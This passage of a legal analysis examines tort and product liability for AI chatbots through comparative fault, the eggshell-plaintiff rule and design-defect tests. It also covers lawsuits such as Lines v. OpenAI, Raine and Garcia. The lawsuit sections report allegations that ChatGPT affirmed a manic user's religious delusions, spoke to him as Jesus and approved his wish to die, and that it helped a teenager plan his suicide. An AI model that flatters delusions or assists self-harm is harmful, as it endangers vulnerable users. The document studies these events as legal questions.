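The objection is correct, but courts have more methods than Yao suggests. Under the Restatement, juries dividing fault should consider how dangerous each party's conduct was, what each knew or intended, and how strongly each contributed to the harm. Those factors leave juries a lot of freedom, which a log would help them use sensibly. It could show whether the user ignored a warning, whether hidden text came just before the bad advice, or who first suggested that a relative was a spy.

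A log of the conversation is less useful for judging what companies did beforehand. It would not show that the developer decided against testing the model on dialect, or that a deployer turned off a filter six months earlier to reduce complaints. A court that relied mainly on the log could put too much blame on the user, whose mistakes are all recorded there. The court would also need the companies' internal records.

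Legislation has not settled how to divide the loss either. Yao notes that California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a complete defence, but does not specify each party's share.

In some cases, the damages may not be divided. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about a shooting in a shop's car park, Florida's Supreme Court held that careless defendants could not reduce their share of the damages by pointing to the gunman's intentional crime. A 2023 statute changed that rule for property owners, but OpenAI is not being sued as one. If the old rule applies to the negligence claim against OpenAI, a jury that found the company partly responsible for the Florida State shooting could not assign most of the damages to the gunman, even if jurors blamed him far more.

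## The eggshell-plaintiff rule: fragile people and unusual inputs

Under the eggshell-plaintiff rule, a wrongdoer pays for the victim's full injury even if the victim was unusually fragile, like someone with an eggshell-thin skull. Calandrillo and Buehler's *Eggshell Economics* explains that American courts have applied the rule for more than a century, even when nobody could have foreseen the victim's condition. A developer that loses the cleaning-products case would therefore pay for the asthmatic user's full injury, not only the cough a healthy user would have had, even though the message did not mention asthma.

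### A kick, a burn and a heart attack

In the classic American case, as the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Vosburg v. Putney* recounts, 11-year-old George Putney reached across the aisle of a Wisconsin classroom and very lightly kicked 14-year-old Andrew Vosburg just below the knee. Vosburg had injured the leg before, and after the kick he lost the use of it. Putney's side argued that disease was already active in the bone, that the kick had at most hastened it, and that the jury should consider only the damage Putney might have expected. In 1891 the state's supreme court rejected that limit, holding that a wrongdoer is liable for every injury that results directly from the wrongful act, foreseeable or not. It still overturned the judgment because the trial judge had allowed an improper question to a doctor.

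In *McNamara v. Village of Clintonville*, the same court had already let a jury award higher damages because an existing disease aggravated an injury. The court distinguished torts from breaches of contract, where the defendant normally pays only for losses the parties could have foreseen. A user who sued a developer only for breaking its terms of service would therefore be unable to rely on the eggshell-plaintiff rule.

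In the leading English case, *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten zinc splashed a worker on the lip. The burn triggered a cancer in tissue that was already prone to it, and he died three years later. By then *Wagon Mound* had limited liability to foreseeable kinds of damage, and nobody would expect a burned lip to cause cancer. Lord Parker, the Lord Chief Justice, held that the employer was liable if it could have foreseen the burn, and that how much damage the burn did depended on the person who suffered it.

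Section 31 of the American Restatement (Third) of Torts goes slightly further. Under it, a wrongdoer is liable for all the harm, even if the victim's existing physical or mental condition, or other characteristic, makes that harm greater than one would expect or of a different type. A plaintiff must normally show that the type of harm was foreseeable, but section 31 removes that requirement for harm that results from the victim's own condition. Lord Parker reached much the same result by treating the cancer as part of the burn.

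The rule can change what a judge must tell the jury. *B. Proximate Cause*, a set of readings on a Harvard website, includes an Iowa decision about Loras Benn, who had heart disease and died of a heart attack six days after a car crash. The trial judge gave the jury only the ordinary instruction on proximate cause. Iowa's supreme court held that this instruction was not enough, because a defendant who causes some injury is liable for its full extent, including the part nobody could have foreseen.

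### The plaintiff must prove a wrong first

Putney's kick was wrongful regardless of the condition of Vosburg's leg. It was unlawful because the teacher had called the class to order, and the court suggested that the same kick in a playground might not have been. The eggshell-plaintiff rule only increases the damages for conduct that is already wrongful, so it does not make careful conduct wrongful.

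Suppose the assistant had correctly told the user to dilute the bleach, open a window and mix in nothing else. The developer would owe nothing, even if the user's asthma was so severe that following this advice caused an attack. The plaintiff must also prove causation as usual. The rule also applies to strict liability, as Advocate Magazine's *The eggshell plaintiff* explains, but the plaintiff must first prove a defect.

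A person's fragility can affect whether the defendant was careless if the defendant knew or should have known about it. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council*, the council knew that a garage worker was almost blind in one eye but gave him no goggles, and a chip of metal destroyed the sight in his good eye. The House of Lords held that the council had to consider how much worse such an accident would be for him than for his colleagues. The loss, L in the Hand formula, was larger for him, so goggles could be a reasonable precaution even if the other workers did not need them.

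### Mental illness and harm that would have come anyway

Section 31 mentions mental conditions, while the corresponding section of the earlier Restatement mentioned only physical ones. Only some states extend the rule to hidden psychological conditions, according to Enjuris' public guide *Eggshell skull rule*. New York does, according to Pospis Law's *The “Egg Shell Skull Rule” in New York Tort Law* (2026), so someone whose carelessness triggers another person's dormant post-traumatic stress pays for the illness.

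*Steinhauser v. Hertz* (1970), a federal appeals case decided under New York law, shows how the rule works. A 14-year-old girl suffered no bodily injuries in a car crash but soon began to behave strangely, and doctors later diagnosed schizophrenia. The court held that the jury could find the defendants liable if the crash had triggered an illness she was already prone to. But the defendants could reduce the damages by showing that she would probably have become ill anyway.

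In English law, the outcome depends more on how the person was involved. In *Page v Smith* (1995), a driver was unhurt in a collision, but an old chronic fatigue illness returned. He won because the other driver could have foreseen a physical injury, even though none occurred. But someone who becomes ill after seeing another person hurt must show that the event could have caused psychiatric illness in a person of ordinary fortitude. The eggshell-plaintiff rule applies only once that requirement is met, so it doesn't help some fragile people.

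The "crumbling skull" rule, as Canadian lawyers call it, reduces damages for harm that was coming anyway, so the defendant pays only for making a fragile person worse off. Suppose the asthma attack costs the user $1 million in care and lost earnings, and the evidence shows a 30 per cent chance that the disease would soon have caused the same loss without the fumes. A court could award $700,000. If asthma had already halved the user's working hours, the developer would pay only for the further hours lost because of the fumes.

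### The user with asthma

This case is straightforward if the developer was careless, because asthma only made the poisoning worse. The developer pays for the near-fatal attack, minus anything the jury deducts for the user's own carelessness. Asthma is so common that the plaintiff would hardly need the eggshell-plaintiff rule. The rule would matter more if the user had a lung disease that nobody at the company had heard of.

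The rule also affects which precautions are worth taking. Suppose bad advice exposes 100 people to fumes. Ninety-nine cough and lose $500 each, and one has an asthma attack that costs $500,000, so the total harm is $549,500. If the developer owed each person only $500, it would pay $50,000, and a $200,000 precaution to prevent the exposure would not seem worth the money. Under the rule it owes the full $549,500, so the precaution is worthwhile. The developer can predict that some users will have asthma, even though it can't predict which ones.

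### The bipolar-disorder suit against OpenAI

Michael Lines, the Californian with bipolar disorder whose case came up earlier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 July 2026. His lawyers call it the first complaint about OpenAI's effect on disabled people, according to *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death* (So, 2026).

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the following allegations. Lines told ChatGPT about his medication and a diagnosis he had received from doctors in 2024. In February 2025 he had a manic episode on a flight, which diverted to Denver. Over the next few weeks he told the GPT-4o model that he believed he was Jesus, and it described a possible "divine calling". By late March it was allegedly speaking to him as Jesus and approving of his wish to die. Lines then took an overdose and spent almost two weeks in hospital,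 where he needed help to breathe.

OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. Deccan Chronicle's *California Man With Bipolar Disorder Says ChatGPT Fueled Delusions*, which carries the Reuters report, adds that the company retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

If a jury finds that OpenAI carelessly released a model that confirms delusions, the company cannot reduce its liability by arguing that a healthier user would have closed the app. Lines still has to prove that the chatbot made him worse. OpenAI could argue, as Putney did, that the disease was already active, since the episode on the plane came before most of the conversations he complains about. In *Raine*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI has also cited the teenager's earlier risk factors.

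Lines can counter that argument with his allegation that he had never had such an intense episode, or any suicidal thoughts, before March 2025. The chat logs may also help him. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reports that the chatbot persisted after he told it he feared he was delusional, when a different reply might have helped. If the jury believes that the chatbot turned a short episode into a long one that ended in an overdose, OpenAI would owe damages for the added harm, but not for treatment he would have needed anyway. He would also have to overcome the argument that a suicide attempt is an intervening act.

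Another plaintiff, a Wisconsin man with no previous diagnosis, says ChatGPT led to more than 60 days in hospital (Steakin, 2025, *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*). If he proves his case, developers will find it harder to blame these injuries on users' existing illnesses. In Futurism's *Reality Break*, a man named Jacquez, who has schizoaffective disorder, says ChatGPT did him no harm until GPT-4o arrived. That suggests the model made a difference, but it is one man's account, and such illnesses can worsen without any outside cause.

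### Are users in crisis a foreseeable class?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimates the share of users who show signs of crisis each week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month and about 900 million by mid-2026, according to the Lines complaint for the later figure. The last column assumes that the shares stayed the same.

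| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the same totals for 800 million users. The complaint's figure of 800,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania is a miscalculation. OpenAI warns that its estimates could change materially, that some users appear in more than one group, and that a detector for something so rare will flag many people by mistake. The estimates cover people who showed signs of a crisis, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them.

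Even so, these users are probably numerous enough that a developer owes them a duty of care regardless of the eggshell-plaintiff rule. In the English case of *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1965), workmen dug a trench in a pavement and guarded it with a long-handled tool laid across the path. A sighted person would have noticed the tool, but a blind man tripped over it and lost his hearing. About one person in 500 (0.2 per cent) was blind, and the House of Lords held that the workmen should have expected blind pedestrians. That proportion is not far above the 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning in a single week. The group at risk is larger, since about 3 per cent of American adults live with bipolar disorder, according to the complaint.

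However, OpenAI published its estimates seven months after Lines's overdose, so they don't prove what it knew when he was using GPT-4o. A review in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that found chatbots may amplify delusions also came later, in March 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*. Facts that were already public are better evidence for Lines. Bipolar disorder is common, and clinical research had long since found religious delusions in roughly 15 to 33 per cent of manic episodes. A competent developer of a chatbot for the whole public should have expected some users to have such delusions.

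Lines still has to identify a reasonable precaution. He wants OpenAI to end conversations about self-harm automatically, but that could leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to. Training the model not to agree with delusions seems better. OpenAI reported that clinicians found 39 per cent fewer undesirable answers from its updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental-health conversations. That is good evidence that the company could reduce such answers by October 2025, but weaker evidence that it could have done so before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024.

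In the complaint, Lines's lawyers draw too strong a conclusion from another result. An earlier version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 27 per cent of more than 1,000 test conversations, which OpenAI had chosen as likely to produce bad answers. The lawyers infer that GPT-4o, a different model, probably failed in about 73 per cent of critical conversations.

Lines can also argue from *Paris*, because he told ChatGPT about his illness and alleges that its memory feature stored it. OpenAI can reply that no employee read the information, whereas people at the council knew about the worker's eye. That reply would be weak if the system used the diagnosis to personalise its answers. A company that builds software to remember a user's illness for conversation could reasonably have it use the same information for safety.

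### Must a developer take inputs as it finds them?

Lawyers often say that a wrongdoer must take the victim as it finds them. A plaintiff might argue that a developer must likewise take inputs as it finds them:

1. A defendant cannot escape liability by pointing to a hidden peculiarity of the victim.
2. Strange phrasing is also a hidden peculiarity, and the user did nothing wrong by writing that way.
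3. The developer invited the whole public to use its assistant, and so accepted all the ways in which people write.
4. The developer therefore cannot escape liability by pointing to the strangeness of the input.

The statement about hidden peculiarities is true only of a defendant who has already done something wrong, and the plaintiff in the cleaning-products case is still trying to prove that the developer did.

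The main mistake is comparing strange phrasing to physical fragility. Vosburg's diseased bone affected how much harm Putney's kick did, but Putney would have kicked a healthy leg too. The strange phrasing affected whether the assistant gave dangerous advice at all. If the user had written in standard English, the assistant would have given its usual warning and nobody would have been hurt. Whether the developer was careless depends on what it should have foreseen and tested, and the eggshell-plaintiff rule does not determine either.

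A developer that invites the public to use its system should, like the workmen in *Haley*, expect people who differ from the average and take reasonable steps to protect them. Many strange inputs are therefore foreseeable, but the invitation does not make the developer liable for failures that no reasonable preparation would have prevented. Holding it liable for those failures would be strict liability, which may be a good policy but needs its own justification.

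If the developer should have had a check for dangerous mixtures, the plaintiff does not need the eggshell-plaintiff analogy, because a claim based on the missing check does not depend on how the input was phrased.

Cases involving distressed users are harder to analyse because the same illness can both produce the unusual messages and make the user more vulnerable to the replies, as Lines's mania allegedly did. Under the eggshell-plaintiff rule, OpenAI would pay for the full harm even if it could not have foreseen how badly he would react. But Lines must still show that a competent developer would have prepared for conversations like his, because the rule does not make unusual messages foreseeable.

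### What the rule on allergies implies for rare inputs

The American rule on allergies is a better guide to strange inputs, because it helps decide whether a maker did anything wrong. Under the Restatement's volume on product liability, a maker must warn about an ingredient if a substantial number of people are allergic to it. The Restatement sets no percentage, but the plaintiff usually has to show that the allergy is not unique to them. The more severe the reaction, the fewer people need to be allergic for their number to count as substantial. The maker doesn't have to warn about an ingredient if people generally know that the product contains it and that it is dangerous.

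In *Wright v. Carter Products* (1957), a woman developed a rash from a deodorant. The maker had received 373 complaints after selling about 82 million jars, roughly one per 220,000 jars. A federal appeals court held that such a low rate did not by itself rule out a duty to warn.

The allergy rule is compatible with the eggshell-plaintiff rule. If only one person in the world reacts to a properly made deodorant, the maker has done nothing wrong and owes that person nothing. But if the maker carelessly lets a corrosive chemical into the jar and everyone who uses it gets a rash, the person with the rare allergy can recover damages for a much worse reaction.

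By analogy, a developer would have to prepare for a way of writing that many people share, but not for one that only one user has ever tried. Dialect and mixed languages qualify, since millions of people use them. It is less clear whether the combination of dialect, old units and symbols does. If it appears in one cleaning question in a million, an assistant that answers 2 billion such questions a year will receive it 2,000 times. Because poisoning can kill, a court could reasonably treat 2,000 as a substantial number, provided that the combination often makes the assistant omit the warning. The user would have a stronger case if an expert showed that dialect alone weakens the warnings, just as an allergic plaintiff benefits from showing that other people react too.

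But warnings are less useful for strange inputs than for allergies. Someone who knows they are allergic to nuts can read the label and buy something else. A general notice that an assistant is less reliable in dialect would not tell the user which answers are dangerous. Lines alleges that proper warnings would have led him to use ChatGPT less and his family to watch him more closely. That is plausible for his family, and for Lines when he was well, but an on-screen notice would probably have done little once he believed he was talking to God.

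The allergy rule also makes sense partly because removing an ingredient that harms a few people may make the product worse for everyone else, so the maker may keep it and print a warning. Correcting a model's weakness in dialect need not make the model worse for people who write in standard English. When a repair takes little effort, as it did for mixed-language prompts, a developer has less excuse than a deodorant maker for leaving a problem in place because it affects few people.

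## American product liability: defects, warnings and foreseeable misuse

The user in the cleaning-products example could also sue under strict product liability, where the jury judges the assistant rather than the developer's conduct. The developer could not win just by showing that it had tested as carefully as anyone could expect. In some product claims, the plaintiff must show that the developer could have foreseen how people would use the assistant, but may not have to show that it could have foreseen the failure. This helps people injured after a strange input.

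### Three kinds of defect

The Restatement's volume on product liability, published in 1998, recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The maker is liable for it even if it took every possible care. This rule will rarely help a plaintiff harmed after a strange input, because all users normally get the same model. No maker intends its product to hurt people, so every design defect would also be a manufacturing defect if a plaintiff could rely on the developer's general intentions, for example by arguing that it meant the assistant to warn about toxic fumes. A better example of a manufacturing defect would be a corrupted copy of the model on one server that gave dangerous answers while the other copies worked properly.

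A design defect is present in every unit, and courts use two main tests to identify one. A product has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and it is not reasonably safe without them. Foreseeability has a different role in each claim:

| Claim | What the jury decides | What the developer must have been able to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whether the developer took reasonable care | The risk, at the time |
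| Manufacturing defect | Whether this unit departed from the design | The use, but not the flaw |
| Design defect, consumer expectations | Whether the product was less safe than ordinary users expect | The use |
| Design defect, Restatement | Whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk | The use and the risk |
| Design defect, California's risk-benefit test | Whether the design's benefits outweigh its risks, judged with hindsight | The use |
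| Warning defect | Whether the product needed a better warning | The risk, and in many states only if experts could have known of it |

The plaintiff must also prove proximate cause in every case, so a bus accident on the way to buy bleach would still be too remote for the developer to be liable.

### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The jury doesn't need to know how the product works or what the maker knew. Florida's Supreme Court reaffirmed this test in a 2015 asbestos case.

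The other test compares a design's risks with its usefulness. Under the Restatement's version, the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risks. Many scholars regard this as essentially a negligence test, since the jury again compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The remaining difference is that the jury judges the design itself, so a developer that spent years testing its assistant could still lose if a safer design was available.

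In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can prove a design defect under either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-benefit test. Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff needs to show only that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court also allowed the jury to use hindsight, which makes the test stricter than negligence.

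Suppose the developer reasonably estimated before release that bad cleaning advice would injure one user a year, at an average cost of $500,000. An automatic check on the assistant's answers would have cost $2 million a year and prevented 80 per cent of those injuries, saving only $400,000 a year, so leaving it out was not careless. But by the time of the trial, records show that the advice injures ten people a year. The check would have saved $4 million a year, and a California jury could find the design defective even though the developer's estimate was reasonable. Under the Restatement, the developer could reply that nobody could have foreseen such a large risk when it released the model.

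### The cleaning-products example under both tests

The user has a strong claim under the consumer-expectations test. Asking a public assistant how to clean a bathroom is an intended use, and people don't expect that writing in dialect will get them advice that could poison them. They might expect the assistant to misunderstand them or ask what they meant. The developer could reply that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, but people who expect a wrong date or a clumsy recipe don't necessarily expect potentially fatal advice.

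The developer would probably argue that the failure is too technical for the consumer expectations test. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver blamed her car's design for the injuries to her ankles in a collision. California's Supreme Court held that the jury should have used only the risk-benefit test, because ordinary experience does not tell people how a car's frame should behave in a particular crash. By contrast, the court said, anyone can recognise that a car that explodes while idling at a stop light is unsafe. Advice to mix two products that together give off toxic gas looks more like the exploding car, while advice about an obscure interaction between two medicines would look more like *Soule*.

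Under the risk-benefit test, the jury should compare the assistant with an otherwise identical one that checks its answers for dangerous mixtures. The benefits of leaving the check out are lower costs, faster answers and fewer unnecessary warnings. The developer may emphasise everything useful that its assistant does, but that does not excuse the missing check, just as a car's usefulness does not excuse a missing seat belt when the maker could have sold the same car with one.

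In a state that follows the Restatement, the user would have to prove that such a check was feasible when the developer released the model and would have caught this answer. If a competitor's assistant gave the right warning in response to the same message, the developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could build a safer one. The competitor's model would have to date from about the same time, so Illingworth's finding that four chatbots in 2026 no longer recommended bromide as a substitute for salt does not prove that a developer could have prevented the mistake when the man asked his question.

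Neither version of the risk-benefit test makes the developer liable for every bad answer. If the failure occurred only with a rare combination of dialect, old units and symbols, and the only known remedy made the assistant much worse for everyone else, the design might not be defective under either version. The consumer-expectations test could still lead to liability because it does not require a better design to exist, which is why makers of complicated products usually object to it.

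### The duty to warn

A warning claim is closer to negligence because a maker cannot describe a danger that nobody knows about. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), another asbestos case, California's Supreme Court held that a maker is strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk only if the risk was known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. If the risk was knowable, the maker cannot defend itself, as it could in negligence, by arguing that a reasonable company would not have warned about it.

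Under that standard, the user's expert could tell the jury that published research on mixed languages made the loss of ordinary safety warnings knowable. The developer's expert would reply that the researchers tested only harmful requests.

The developer could argue that it warned users with an on-screen notice that the assistant can make mistakes, but that notice doesn't tell them which answers are dangerous. It could also argue that bleach bottles carry their own warnings and that the danger of mixing bleach is widely known. American manufacturers usually don't have to warn about obvious dangers. But this user asked because they didn't know what was safe, and the assistant's answer gave them a reason to ignore the warning on the bottle.

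The plaintiff must also show that a better warning would have prevented the injury. Many states presume that people follow an adequate warning, but California does not. The user could easily persuade a jury that they would not have mixed the products if the answer had mentioned toxic gas. They would find it harder to show that a notice about dialect on a help page would have made a difference, because few people read help pages before cleaning a bathroom.

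The duty to warn can continue after the product is sold. Under the Restatement, a seller must warn existing users if it knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify the people at risk, can reach them effectively, and the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. A lawnmower maker may be unable to find every owner, but an AI developer can show every user a warning the next time they open the assistant, so it has little excuse for not doing so once it learns of a dangerous weakness. Unlike the lawnmower maker, it can also often repair the product remotely.

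### Cologne on a candle and a woman in a car boot

A maker must expect people to use its product in ways it never intended. The classic case is *Moran v. Fabergé*, which Maryland's highest court decided in 1975. Two teenagers, Nancy Moran and a friend, wanted to scent a lit candle. The friend poured some of Fabergé's Tigress cologne onto it, below the flame. The cologne, which was mostly alcohol, caught fire and burned Moran. The bottle carried no warning that the cologne was flammable.

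The jury found for Moran, but the trial judge overturned the verdict. Fabergé argued that it could not have foreseen anyone pouring cologne on a candle. The state's highest court restored the verdict, holding that Fabergé only had to foresee that its cologne might come close to a flame where people normally keep it. For example, someone at a dressing table might light a cigarette beside an open bottle or knock the bottle onto a burning candle. Adding a warning to the label would have cost almost nothing.

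*Moran* was a negligence case, but courts reason about misuse in much the same way under strict liability. Like the court in *Hughes*, the Maryland court described the danger generally and treated the strange event as one way it could cause harm. An assistant's normal surroundings include spelling mistakes, slang, mixed languages and people who don't know what information matters. A developer that could foresee such messages would gain little by showing that no one had sent that exact message before.

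In *Daniell v. Ford* (1984), by contrast, a federal judge in New Mexico ruled that using a car boot to attempt suicide was unforeseeable as a matter of law. A woman had climbed into the boot of a Ford LTD, intending to kill herself, and closed the lid. She changed her mind but could not get out for nine days. She sued Ford for not fitting a release inside the boot and not warning her that there was none. The judge reasoned that the boot was for carrying luggage and a spare tyre, and that she had shut herself in deliberately.

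The judge in *Daniell* distinguished the woman, who had deliberately climbed into the boot, from someone trapped by accident, but a release inside the boot would have helped both of them. If the judge had asked whether Ford could foresee people getting trapped in its cars' boots, the answer would probably have been yes. After several children died that way, federal regulators required a release inside the boots of new cars sold from September 2001. *Daniell* is still useful to developers whose users deliberately harm themselves, but less so if the product contributed to the decision, since nobody suggested that the car had encouraged the woman to climb in.

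Even foreseeable misuse can reduce damages. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise, the jury divides fault between the parties. A user who spent days tricking an assistant into recommending a toxic mixture might therefore receive little or nothing. Writing in dialect is not misuse, so it would not reduce a user's damages on this ground.

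### What terms of use can and cannot do

Developers' terms of use usually prohibit dangerous activities and tell users not to rely on the answers, but these terms do not prevent an injured person from suing over a defect. Under the Restatement, a seller of a new product cannot use a disclaimer or waiver to defeat a claim for physical injury. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), California's Supreme Court held that a car dealer's contractual limits on its responsibility did not affect its strict liability to the buyer. Someone who never agreed to the terms, such as a child breathing fumes in the next room, can also argue that the terms do not bind them. A child who did agree can usually cancel the contract.

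A rule against a particular use, like other precautions against misuse, is evidence that the developer foresaw that use. Enforcing the rule, for example by stopping the assistant from giving dangerous instructions, is a real precaution, but the rule protects nobody if the developer lets the assistant help people break it.

Terms can still affect a case. If the user saw a clear instruction and ignored it, the jury can reduce the damages for the user's own fault. The terms may also determine which court hears the claim, or send it to a private arbitrator. Terms between businesses can do much more. A developer could require a supermarket to keep the chemical check switched on and to repay any damages that result from turning it off. An injured customer could still sue both companies, but the supermarket might bear the whole cost in the end.

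### *Garcia* and whether a model is a product

These rules apply only to products. The Restatement defines a product as tangible property sold for use or consumption, and includes other things, such as electricity, if people buy and use them in a similar way. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that Character.AI relied on the tangibility requirement in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over the death of Sewell Setzer III.

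Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument on 21 May 2025. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from "defects in the Character A.I. app rather than ideas or expressions" within it. The boy's mother, Megan Garcia, complained about aspects of the app's design, such as its lack of proper age checks. Judge Conway reasoned that even if the conversations ultimately harmed Sewell, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

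*Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes how Judge Conway let other parts of the case continue too. On Garcia's allegations, the companies had a duty of care because they knew about the app's dangers and created a foreseeable risk by releasing it. Garcia's failure-to-warn claim survived because she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. Google could be liable as a component maker because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology to the app's underlying model. Judge Conway also declined to decide, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

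In July she refused to let the companies appeal before trial. They settled six months later on largely undisclosed terms, and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling resolved. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025), the court found that the app can be a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open when the case settled. Both descriptions are defensible, because Judge Conway answered the question only to decide whether the suit could continue, at a stage when she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Her decision does not bind other judges, though they may follow it if they find it persuasive.

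Her distinction between design and ideas could weaken the claim of the user in the cleaning-products example, whose injury came from a piece of information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people used a reference book to identify wild mushrooms, ate some, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court in California held that the information in the book was not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. The court added that software might be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for.

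The developer would compare its assistant to the mushroom book, and the user would compare it to the charts. An assistant has something in common with each, but no author wrote or checked the dangerous sentence, and the assistant produced it in response to one person's question. The user should avoid basing the claim on the sentence alone. A claim that the assistant lacked a check on its answers concerns the design, and *Garcia* supports treating that as a product claim. The developer could reply that this distinction is empty, because the design is defective only because of what the assistant then says. Judge Conway did not have to resolve that problem, because age checks can operate without any judgement about a chatbot's words.

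Courts have faced similar arguments about social media. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that they have refused to exclude such technology from product law altogether and have instead examined how its design works, including its default settings and safeguards. In March 2026, plaintiffs won verdicts in New Mexico and California against prominent social media companies over harm to children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Those companies mostly display what other people wrote, whereas an AI developer's own model writes the answers. This makes it easier to connect the content to the developer, although the design is harder to separate from the content.

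Even a clear ruling that assistants are products would leave gaps. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence as the main basis for claims against developers. He says product liability is hard to apply in some cases, including models that a company releases openly or uses only internally. He also criticises product law for focusing especially on consumers' interests, since AI may benefit or injure many people who never use it.

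### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September. In August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They allege that the chatbot became Adam's confidant, drew him away from his family, discussed methods of suicide and, by April, was helping him plan his death.

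The Raines say in their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), that Adam's death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of OpenAI's design choices. They allege that the company's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI never stopped the conversations. The Raines say it had the technology to stop them, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

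Those allegations fit both design tests. Ayanian explains that the Raines use the consumer expectations test, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The comparison with copyright supports the other test, because it suggests that a safer design was already available. But recognising a request for song lyrics may be much easier than deciding when to end a conversation with a distressed teenager, and ending it could also do harm. The alleged 200 flags are better evidence, because they would show that OpenAI's software could recognise what Adam was writing about.

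OpenAI replied on 25 November 2025 that Adam's death resulted, at least in part, from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as TechSpot reports. It cited its terms of use, including a clause against treating the chatbot's output as the only source of truth. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that OpenAI also cited a rule against using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

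OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says Adam told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts since age 11, that people had ignored his requests for help, and that a higher dose of his medication had made him worse. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) also reports the company's claim that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The full chat logs are under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's account. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's response disturbing and said Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to behave.

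The phrase "unforeseeable use" deserves little weight, because defence lawyers routinely list every defence that might apply, and a defendant can lose one by leaving it out. Taken literally, it is the weakest part of OpenAI's reply, because the company's own rules prohibited that use, which suggests that OpenAI foresaw it. OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning only after Adam's death, but if the Raines are right about the flags, those date from his own conversations.

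*Daniell*, the obvious precedent for OpenAI to cite, fits the facts poorly. Ford made the boot for luggage, while OpenAI offers ChatGPT for conversation, and talking about one's troubles is an ordinary kind of conversation. The Raines also allege that the product contributed to Adam's suicide. OpenAI has a better argument on causation, because Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts might persuade a jury that he would have died anyway. ChatGPT's repeated advice to seek help also matters, though a jury could accept that it gave this advice 100 times and still find that other messages counteracted it.

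The California courts have since combined the case with others. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, an order dated 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI and recommended San Francisco as the place to hear them. The plaintiffs who requested coordination said their cases involved the same product and many of the same defects, including a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms and a tendency to agree with users. OpenAI supported the request. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate in one of the Soelberg suits. Judge Murphy also paused all challenges to the plaintiffs' legal theories until the courts assigned a judge to the combined cases.

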